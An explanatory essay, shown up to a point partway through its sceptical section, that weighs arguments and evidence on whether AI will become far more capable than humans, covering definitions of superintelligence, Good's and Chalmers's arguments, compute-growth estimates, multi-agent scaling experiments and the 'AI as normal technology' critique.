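# Will AI become far more capable than humans? The arguments, the possible limits and the evidence

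## What "far more capable than humans" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a contract or proving a theorem. A long-standing goal of the field is human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Many forecasts predict that once AI reaches this level, it will go on to become far-superhuman AI, also called superintelligence or ASI, which would outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on nearly all tasks.

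People who argue about whether AI will become far more capable than humans often mean different things by the phrase. One person may mean a program that does better than an average office worker, and another a program that does better than the whole pharmaceutical industry. Evidence that answers the question for one of them may not answer it for the other.

### Compared with whom

There is no single human level for AI to pass. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ enormously at any given kind of cognitive work, and that a machine may have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, adds that no individual brain is "human level" at everything, since nobody can match the best person in every line of work. So a claim that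 AI is ahead must specify the human performance it is being compared with. Four such yardsticks are common, and the design of a drug shows how much they differ.

Suppose the task is to find a molecule that blocks a protein involved in some disease without poisoning the patient. Most people could not propose a plausible molecule at all, so an AI that proposes mediocre ones already outperforms the typical person. To outperform the best expert, it has to do better than a chemist who has learned from thirty years of failed candidates. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses this second comparison, reserving "superhuman AI" for systems clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems. An AI could outperform every expert individually and still do worse than a large group of them, such as a drug company where thousands of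 specialists divide the work, check one another and keep at it for a decade.

If the company has the same AI, the system is being compared with people who use AI, and it comes out ahead only if they add nothing to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who presented AI as a "normal technology" in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think this is the fair comparison. They doubt that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. They make an exception for chess, where a person teamed with the machine can hardly do better than defer to it. OpenAI apparently accepts the same comparison but expects AI to come out ahead. *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, a short news item by Tiwari (2026), reports that OpenAI describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when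 they have AI assistance.

### Faster, more numerous, better in kind

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways to be far more capable than humans. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent", as the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry puts it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three to the ways one baker might be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

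In drug design, a faster system would do a career's worth of chemical reasoning in a week. A system running as many copies would put ten thousand of them to work, each on a different candidate drug. A system that is better in kind would work out why a whole family of molecules keeps failing, which no chemist would ever have done.

Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Extra copies help only where the work splits into parts that can be done in parallel, and the copies have to spend effort on communicating. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. But a fast mind still has to wait for slow processes in the outside world, such as the growth of a cell culture. It is not obvious what "ten times" better in quality would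 mean.

Bostrom thought that each of the three forms could eventually produce the others, so they all have the same "indirect reach" even though they are directly good at different tasks. That may be right given unlimited time, but it matters much less to a forecast for the next fifteen years, when a vast workforce of ordinary digital minds and one mind of a new kind could do very different things. According to the EA Forum, Bostrom's definition of the collective form requires performance that vastly outstrips "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, so a crowd of AI copies that only equals a good company would not qualify.

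### Capability and power

Designing a molecule shows capability, which is how well a system does a task. Getting the resulting medicine approved, manufactured and prescribed takes power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as "the ability to modify one's environment". Much of that ability lies outside any individual mind. People today are biologically similar to their ancestors before modern technology, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

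An AI could therefore be far better than humans at the task and still change very little. Its candidate drug would still have to be tested on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that societies will not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Much of their disagreement with believers in superintelligence is about whether greater capability would lead to power.

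A shortage of AI-designed medicines in pharmacies is therefore weak evidence that AI is bad at designing them. But an AI's ability can't be fully separated from its effects on the world. Some tasks, such as running a company, consist largely of changing the world. And much of our knowledge about which molecules work comes from trials, so a system that cannot experiment will eventually design worse drugs than one that can.

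### Two published bars

The lower of two widely used bars comes from AI Impacts, which in 2022 defined superhuman AI as a set of AI systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some. Human level here appears to mean doing each task as well as the people most proficient at it, for roughly what their labour costs, so even this lower bar is well above the typical person's ability.

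*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar for AGI at the ability of the median person and the bar for ASI much higher. On virtually all tasks, an ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also work about ten times faster than they do. If the group had 20,000 experts, the ASI would do the equivalent of 200,000 person-years of skilled work in about a year.

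The definition limits people to 2010 technology because they become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on technology, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and giving it the task, which they could not do in ten years with 2010 technology. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test close to comparing AI with people who use AI, in which a system would count as ASI once it did as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. They decided against this test, noting that it would be harder to meet, possibly much harder.

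AI could meet the weaker definition without meeting the stronger one. Suppose that in 2040 AI systems do any desk job as well as its best practitioners and for less money, and are far better than anyone at mathematics and programming. In drug design, each system equals the best chemist, and thousands of copies together achieve about as much as a large drug company. The same pattern holds in diplomacy, history and most of biology. This would be superhuman AI by AI Impacts' definition, and it would transform the economy. It would not be ASI by DeepMind's definition, because on most tasks it would not outperform the large group. Someone who predicted "superhuman AI by 2040" and someone who predicted "no superintelligence by 2040" could both claim to be right.

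Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this middle ground, saying that expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence between their AGI and their ASI. The size of the middle ground depends on whether running more copies of AI systems at higher speed makes them more capable as a group. The paper's authors find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each sped up by orders of magnitude, would fall short of ASI. They also leave open which kinds of tasks groups of AI systems can do better than their individual members. In the imagined 2040, grouping turns out to bring only modest gains on most tasks.

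### How developers make AI more capable

An AI system gets its abilities from training. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. They have it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and after each error the training process adjusts the values slightly to improve the network's predictions. After training, the values normally stay fixed while people use the system.

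Reinforcement learning usually comes after this. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The method is easiest to apply to checkable tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can score automatically, such as proofs, programs with tests and games. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages of training, which often use artificially generated tasks, have started to match and overtake text prediction in the computing power they use.

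Developers can also use extra computation when a system produces an answer, by having it work through a long chain of intermediate steps or make many attempts and select one. This improves results, but with today's systems they level off fairly soon as the computation grows.

Effective compute combines computing power with the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the computation, the same machines count for three times as much. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, for cheaper hardware, larger investment and better algorithms:

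1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year and warn that every factor is uncertain. Effective compute measures an input to AI, and ten times as much of it need not make AI ten times as capable. Research feedback, also called recursive self-improvement, could raise the growth rate itself. AI would speed up AI research, which would yield better AI, which would speed up research again.

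### Realistic paths, and four ways of falling short

Mathematicians have defined a theoretical agent, AIXI, that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. No other agent, human or machine, can beat its average score over all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. AIXI marks the top of the scale of intelligence, but no computer can run it, and its definition doesn't show how far up that scale anyone can get.

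AI Impacts uses Niagara Falls to show that something can be physically possible but not feasible. Ten minutes ago the water was in some exact arrangement, but people may never be able to recreate that arrangement on purpose. AI Impacts thinks superhuman AI does not face this kind of obstacle, but it still asks separately whether such AI is possible, whether people could feasibly build it and whether they would have an incentive to. It calls the incentive relatively uncertain, since social or legal consequences could cancel out the profits.

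On this view, a realistic path stays within known physics, assumes plausible budgets and institutions, and comes with a stated period. The budget condition alone greatly reduces the growth one can project. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, it would increase by a factor of ten billion. But that assumes investment grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 9,500-fold over the decade, which would take yearly spending from $100 billion to several times the output of the whole world economy. If spending stays flat and only hardware and algorithms improve, Genewein and colleagues' conservative rate is fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. That is still an enormous increase, but about a ten-thousandth of the first figure. The stated period matters because without one a claim is hard to refute. For example, AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is likely "at some point",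 and fifty years without it would not prove that wrong.

Within these limits, AI might fail to get far ahead of people in four ways:

- It meets a ceiling, a limit that the task or the world sets and that more intelligence does not raise. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the game has no headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible one. Go turned out to have plenty.
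- It stalls. Progress stops or slows for a long time because data, money, chips or ideas run short, although headroom remains.
- Its capability stays uneven, or "jagged", far above people on some tasks and below them on others.
- People halt it deliberately, by stopping or capping development that could have continued.

Several of these can hold at once, and they can be hard to tell apart from outside. If AI-designed drugs stopped getting better, it might be because the human body is only so predictable, or because developers had run out of trial data to train on. The difference matters because a ceiling is permanent, while a good idea can end a stall and a newly elected government can lift a halt.

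In late 2026 the most visible of the four is unevenness. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from late 2025, described systems that could outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but were still "spikey", with serious weaknesses. Their best results have improved since. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time; the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system's core, with draft repairs. Much of the evidence for these results comes from the developers themselves, and nearly all of the results are on tasks where the output can be checked. The same systems still have trouble learning continually after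 training, keeping track of very long material, and planning and making decisions in changing surroundings. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that current methods will not reach even human-level AGI without further additions, though a great many researchers are now working on those additions.

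## The argument that AI will go far beyond humans

Today's AI methods probably need additions before they yield even a human-level system. The main argument that AI will go far beyond humans doesn't depend on those methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that people design machines by thinking. A machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" would therefore be better than people at designing machines. It could design a better machine, that machine could do the same, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

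Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's systems. According to the excerpts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong. The argument can't be used to predict the date, because it starts from a machine that already outdoes every human and doesn't cover how to build it.

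An earlier version of Good's argument helps explain his optimism. Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but a baby Newton or better would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. On this view, once AI reaches the human level, going slightly beyond it adds very little difficulty. People who doubt that AI will go far beyond humans often doubt this claim.

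### Chalmers's three premises

Good's argument is a few sentences long and skips several steps. Chalmers (2010) filled them in with a philosophical analysis, *The Singularity*. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+, where "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 he gave human-level AI better than even odds by 2100, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

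All three levels compare AI with individual people, and Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. His AI++ is therefore close to what Bostrom called quality superintelligence. A vast, fast workforce of ordinary digital minds might meet Google DeepMind's definition of ASI even if none of them was AI++.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would lack real understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, which is the sensible choice for a question about capability.

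The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

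This premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010, because developers build AI with machine learning, a method they have extended many times. But current training partly resembles emulation, because a network that learns to predict human writing is learning, at least in part, to reproduce what people already think. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which holds that systems trained mainly on human ideas can recombine those ideas but cannot form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a modern model could work out general relativity if it were trained on as much text as it is now, but with only science from before Newton. Reinforcement learning is a partial answer, since it rewards results whether or not a person would have produced them.

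Chalmers supports the third premise with a version of Good's argument. Each AI designs a successor that is significantly more intelligent than itself, and enough such steps lead to AI++. The argument assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this thesis. Suppose that each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the newest system is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first:

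1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107

Now suppose that the gains halve, so that a 10 percent improvement leads to a 5 percent one, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they come to only about 21 percent:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21

Both sequences start with the same 10 percent, so people could not tell from a first round of AI improving AI which sequence they were in. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example gives his reply some support, but Turing was working in a field where almost everything remained to be discovered. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad mainly criticizes the assumption that such growth would last.

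The numbers also require a unit of intelligence, and nobody has one. Chalmers recognises this and restates the argument without one. His version needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. That link has to be established separately for each ability. An AI that kept getting better at writing AI programs would get better at designing drugs only if the two skills improved together, or if it could build a separate system that designed drugs well. Chalmers thinks the second possibility makes the link more plausible.

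### The defeaters

Chalmers concludes only that AI++ will come "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they already have to create intelligent systems. He avoids defining it as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion trivially true. A nuclear war, a ban on research or a general unwillingness to continue would be a defeater. AI+ systems might also refuse to create successors, perhaps because their designers made them that way. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because people and machines would then lack the ability itself.

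Shortages are harder to classify. Chalmers lists limited resources among the defeaters, but he admits that a designer without enough energy or money could also be said to lack the ability. He adds that most feedback loops in nature stop because some resource runs out. So if chips or electricity ran short for thirty years and AI stopped at the level of the best human, his conclusion could still be true. Anyone forecasting far-superhuman AI by some date also has to rule out the defeaters, which his argument isn't meant to do.

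He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or AI systems will not want to continue or will prevent others from doing so. But he doubts that prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then develop such AI first.

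### From brains to incentives

AI Impacts also argues that AI will surpass people, but it has a lower level of capability in mind, at which AI systems together match the best people at virtually everything and substantially surpass them at some things. Its argument therefore doesn't need AI to improve AI.

The first step is that human-level intelligence is physically possible, because human brains have it. AI Impacts notes a small gap in this proof. Each brain might have room to specialise in only one career. If so, a machine that could do every career would have to hold far more than any one brain does, and might cost more. AI Impacts therefore uses all of humanity's brains together as the proof. With that change, this is the strongest step in the argument.

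The second step is that we know of no reason to think brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. People do seem to be near the limit on some tasks. Someone choosing lunch from a menu or making a booking already gets most of the value available, although a machine could do it faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts thinks there is substantial room for improvement on a wide range of other tasks, but says it has not seen a careful accounting. So this step rests largely on a lack of evidence against it, which is weaker support than a measurement would be.

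The third step is that the brain evolved under constraints that machines don't share. Energy was scarce, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. AI Impacts concludes from these three steps that superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible. It then argues that such AI is probably also feasible to build, partly because existing AI already does many things human minds do, such as recognising images and writing. The point about existing AI was a cautious one in 2022, and progress since then has made it much stronger.

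The remaining steps are about the incentive to build superhuman AI. It could do most human work better or more cheaply, so its economic value should be at least on the scale of the global labour market. Its creators could expect to keep a substantial part of that value, as other software companies do, so somebody will probably build it. This estimate of the value assumes that AI can get well past the human level, so it depends on the second step. AI Impacts labels only the incentive step of the argument uncertain.

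The most confident recent statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book is mainly about danger, but the danger it describes depends on machines being able to become far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares cite much the same facts as AI Impacts, including the brain's biological limits and the speed of computer hardware, with far less hedging. They are confident about where AI development will lead if it continues, but much less confident about when. They don't assume that it will continue, and they want governments to stop it by treaty.

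### What fast hardware does and doesn't show

The most often quoted evidence about machines' advantages is a comparison of hardware. AI Impacts takes it from a summary of Bostrom by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith.

| | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest switching | hundreds of times a second | about 2 billion times a second | about 10 million |
| Signal speed | hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second | about 1 million |
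| Size | fits in a skull | can fill a warehouse | no fixed limit |

The figures are right, but they don't mean that a machine thinks ten million times as fast as a person. A desktop computer from 2005 already had that advantage in switching speed, but it couldn't hold a conversation. A computer does very little in one tick of its clock, while the brain's billions of neurons work at the same time, each combining signals from thousands of others. In another of the passages on organism.earth, Good expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times as fast as the brain, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel".

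The comparison shows that the limits neurons and skulls place on human intelligence don't apply to intelligence in general. It doesn't show whether anyone can find programs that make good use of the faster hardware, or which tasks would benefit from more thinking. For example, a faster chemist can't shorten a drug trial that takes three years because the disease takes three years to progress.

Genewein and colleagues offer a more useful list, because it covers what AI systems can do with their hardware. Current language models can take in several books in seconds. More computing power lets a system think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once. An AI system's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it already memorises large parts of the internet. It can move to a better computer when one becomes available. Developers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned.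 The copies can also share what they learn directly, even by averaging the changes that each copy's experience makes to the network's numerical values, whereas a human expert has to teach an apprentice slowly and some of the knowledge is lost.

In drug design, the last two would probably matter most. A laboratory that trained one excellent AI chemist would have ten thousand copies of it the next day, and each could learn from the others' failures, which no drug company can do with people.

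All of these advantages grow with computing power, so Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems are counted. That condition matters because most of the advantages are in speed, memory and numbers, which give little evidence about whether a single system would have better ideas. Slow communication, one of the brain's handicaps, may even be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that it forces people to compress what they know into deep and general concepts, which a machine with fast connections may never need to form.

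### Four pathways, and the growth behind them

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from human-level AI to far-superhuman AI, and think that several could happen at once:

- Developers could scale up what they already do, with larger models, more data and more computing power.
- They could find new methods, such as a different kind of network or a way for systems to keep learning after training.
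- Many AI systems could work together as a firm or a market does, and achieve things that none of them could alone.
- AI could speed up AI research, by improving the designs of its successors, by producing data for them to learn from, or by dividing research work more efficiently.

Only the first pathway has a long enough record to extrapolate from. New methods are nearly impossible to predict, and nobody yet understands how large groups of AI systems behave. AI-driven research has no precedent, and Genewein and colleagues think its progress could accelerate explosively, fade quickly or fall anywhere in between. Having four pathways makes the argument more robust, since one can fail without the others failing. But they share some inputs, and a lasting shortage of chips would slow at least three of them.

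Effective compute drives the first pathway and helps the others. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold a year. At that rate, it increases a thousandfold in three years and ten billionfold in ten. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could run ten billion copies in ten years, which is more than the number of people alive now.

Investment cannot outgrow the economy for long. If it stopped growing, the yearly growth rate would fall from tenfold to about fourfold, which would still give 64-fold growth in three years and about a millionfold in ten. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. If algorithms also stopped improving, the only gains would come from hardware, whose performance per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, and they would total less than 60-fold over the decade.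 Most of the growth that would remain without rising investment therefore comes from better algorithms, which depend on research.

How much the difference between ten billion and a million matters depends on how capability grows with compute. If capability rises by one step each time effective compute grows tenfold, the full trend gives ten steps in ten years. Without growth in investment it gives six, which is still more than half. If capability instead grew in proportion to compute, it would end up ten thousand times lower without that growth. Genewein and colleagues think either relationship could hold, or anything in between. In either case, the calculation is much better evidence that today's AI abilities will become cheap than that new abilities will appear.

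### Do a million copies make a superintelligence?

Genewein and colleagues think that millions or billions of sped-up human-level systems would add up to far-superhuman AI. If they are right, making human-level AI cheap enough to run at that scale might be enough. Nobody would need to build a mind better than a human one, and most doubts about Chalmers's third premise would stop mattering.

How much the copies could achieve together depends on how their efforts combine. In the best case, they make independent attempts and an easy test identifies any success. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a molecule that works, 30,000 copies have about a 95 percent chance that at least one of them does. But the copies might all have the same ideas, there might be no easy test, or the work might be impossible to divide because each step needs the result of the one before.

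Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied the first problem. They asked how many independent agents a team of AI agents is really worth, and calculated this from the team's size *N* and a number *ρ* that measures how far the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones:

effective size = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

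If *ρ* is 0.5, a team of 30 agents is equivalent to about two independent agents, and so is a team of a million.

In the main experiments, up to 30 copies of a small language model answered questions, read one another's answers and then revised their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies had an effective size of about 1.2. The copies agreed almost completely before reading one another's answers, so discussion didn't cause this. On mathematical problems without answer options, discussion did reduce the effective size. Debating teams levelled off at about 1.8, while copies that only reconsidered their own answers reached about six. But many of the additional answers were wrong in different ways, so the higher figure overstates the gain. Mixing models from different developers was the only change tested that got past the ceiling.

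The models were mostly small, the questions were short, and every agent in a team had the same job. Agreement is also not a problem when the answer is right. So the experiment is fair evidence that asking one model many times adds little, but weaker evidence about an organisation that divides its work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that did divide their work. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks such as web research, financial analysis and software engineering. On financial analysis, which splits naturally into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. On tasks where a single agent already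 succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, adding more agents tended to make the results worse. Teams whose members worked separately and unchecked multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator.

But the teams had no more computing power in total than the single agent, so each member had less. This is the right way to test how best to use a fixed amount of computing power, but in the argument from copies that amount grows enormously. A team that loses to a single agent with equal computing power might win with a thousand times as much. The paper's statistical model also accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so the 45 percent threshold is a rough tendency.

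More resources don't remove the overhead of coordination, though. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams that worked well improved up to a certain size and then declined. The amount of text they processed grew with the square of the number of agents, so doubling a team made it about four times as expensive to run. In logical reasoning, one model's accuracy fell by about 27 percent when the number of agents rose from one to eight.

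Human organisations avoid this problem by not having everyone talk to everyone, and AI systems could do the same, and might do it better. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who could talk to every employee and so need fewer layers of management. Developers could also train copies into different specialists and then copy each specialist as many times as they liked, which would reduce the sameness that Bertalanič and Fortuna found. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among AI agents is often superficial at present, and that it is an open question whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more together than its members could separately.

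AI groups can be inefficient and still outperform groups of people, who also duplicate one another's work and defer to their loudest members. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that their formula fits classic studies of human groups too.

So millions of human-level copies would probably be far superhuman at tasks that divide into parts and have results that are easy to check. On long chains of reasoning, running faster would help a great deal, but adding copies would help much less. On tasks that call for judgement and can't be checked quickly, a million copies with the same blind spot might be little better than one. These experiments used small teams of systems that were below human level at many things, so they are a weak guide to how a million better systems would perform. Still, they give little reason to assume that adding copies would bring an advantage on virtually all tasks, as DeepMind's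 definition requires.

### Where the argument could fail

The best-supported part of the argument is that machines can match people. Brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, and AI keeps doing more of what brains do. The claim that AI will go far beyond people needs further premises, and it depends mostly on four of them.

The argument that AI will go far beyond humans requires that it be possible to perform much better than humans do. If the best chemists' predictions about a molecule were already close to the best anyone could make, neither better minds nor more copies would help much. Chalmers and AI Impacts both treat it as unlikely that evolution stopped near the upper limit of intelligence, and that seems right for intelligence in general. It is less obvious for individual tasks, and neither argument includes a measurement of how much room for improvement remains.

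Progress also has to last long enough for AI to get far beyond human ability. The argument from copies requires less progress, because cheaper computing would be enough, but that would still take years of improvements in hardware and algorithms. Good's intelligence explosion can happen only if research gains don't shrink too quickly from one generation of AI to the next.

The premise with the least support is that AI's advantage will be broad. AI could surpass any group of people at mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, but remain roughly level with them in diplomacy. Chalmers calls it an open question how far different abilities rise together, and the experiments with groups of agents found large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

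Finally, the argument assumes that nobody will deliberately stop the process, or at least not everywhere and permanently. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were of this kind, and a ban could also remove the incentive that AI Impacts is least sure of. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have the fewest doubts about what AI could become, are trying to get the process stopped.

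## The argument that there is little above human ability to reach

Some sceptics think it hardly matters whether evolution stopped near the limit of possible intelligence, because most of what people can do comes from tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge, all of which developed long after the human brain evolved. Others argue that people can already understand anything that can be understood, that intelligence has no single scale on which AI could surpass humans, or that AI far more capable than humans is mathematically impossible. If correct, some of these arguments would limit AI to roughly present human performance, but others would still allow it to outperform any organisation on Earth.

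### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case of this kind in their 2025 essay. A prehistoric person brought to the present would be hopeless at predicting elections, despite having much the same brain as a modern forecaster, because they would lack the forecaster's polls, statistics and training. In a later guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, including AI. An advance in AI can therefore improve both sides of a comparison between AI and people.

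The other half of their case is about tasks. In a talk with the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguished three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess the limit is computational, because people cannot examine enough positions. In writing it is intrinsic, because a cleverer author can't do much more for the reader once a report is clear and accurate. In medical research it is a lack of knowledge, which more thinking does not supply. Narayanan believes most tasks are unlike chess. He and Kapoor expect many of them to have a high "irreducible error", the error that even the best predictor would make because events are partly random. They think people are already close to that limit in many areas, and offered forecasting and persuasion as test cases.

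Suppose, for example, that nine out of ten drugs fail in human trials, and that even a perfect reasoner could predict only three of those nine failures from the data available beforehand. Dropping those three drugs would raise the success rate from one in ten to one in seven. That improvement would be worth billions, but it is much smaller than a chess program's advantage over a grandmaster.

If people are near the irreducible error on most tasks, AI cannot meet Google DeepMind's definition of ASI, which covers virtually all tasks. The point about tools shows only that AI may never get far ahead of people who use the same AI. It doesn't rule out ASI, because the definition limits people to 2010 technology.

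The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. The group argues that the best performer in a village loses to the best in a large city, who loses to the best in the world, and that better methods then raise the record again. It considers the current record no more likely to be the limit of what is possible than the fastest runner's speed is to be the speed of light.

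A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that the greatest minds seem to cluster at a similar level. World population has grown from about 50 million in Aristotle's time to 8 billion, yet today's greatest thinkers seem roughly as able as he was. But if ability follows a bell curve, this pattern would appear even without a ceiling. The most able of 50 million people should be about 5.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average, and the most able of 8 billion about 6.3, so a population 160 times as large adds less than one standard deviation. So neither the clustering nor the fact that new geniuses overtake old ones is good evidence of how far intelligence can rise above the human level.

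Better evidence comes from tasks for which the brain uses a very inefficient method. The blog Second Thoughts calculates that a phone's processor can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers using roughly the energy in 0.00003 grams of fat. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes. The blog's author thinks people are much less bad at chess than at multiplication. Nobody has worked out whether a task such as judging a business plan is more like multiplication or writing a clear report.

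Narayanan and Kapoor object that this kind of reply treats human ability as biological, an idea they reject. Their objection is fair, since much of the AI Futures argument is about brains. But they also concede that the irreducible error isn't a fixed number and that better data and training can reduce it. The remaining dispute is whether people would always share in the improvement.

### Whether a person still adds anything

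*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, objects to comparing AI with people who use it. The claim that AI cannot be more intelligent than people acting with its help is true almost by definition, because a person can always copy the AI's answer, so any improvement in the AI also improves the pair. A more informative test is whether the pair does better than the AI alone, which shows whether the person adds anything.

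Chess has the longest record on whether people can add anything to a program's play. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, in which teams of people and programs, known as centaurs, did strikingly well. According to Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the best such teams were still better than programs alone at ninety-minute games in 2008, but by 2013 this was in doubt. People did not help in games lasting a minute or less, though they apparently still did when they had a day for each move. The blogger oliviahelens dates the end of the human contribution to about 2013.

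Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' lead in chess to speed. The 2026 reply offers two counterexamples that do not depend on speed. One is proving theorems, where AI systems have solved problems that people had worked on for years. The other is predicting a protein's shape, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40 percent before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. The reply describes the earlier figure as human performance, but scientists achieved it using the best software they had. AlphaFold showed that even with those tools, they had been far from the limit. Once they had AlphaFold, they could predict as well as it could, so comparing AI with people who use it shows no gap in any such case.

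Evidence from other work supports the same conclusion, though much of it is old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of them was better alone. Pairs tended to beat that standard when people were stronger than the AI and to fall short of it when the AI was stronger. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. In one on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. Pairs also tended to do better at creating content than at making decisions.

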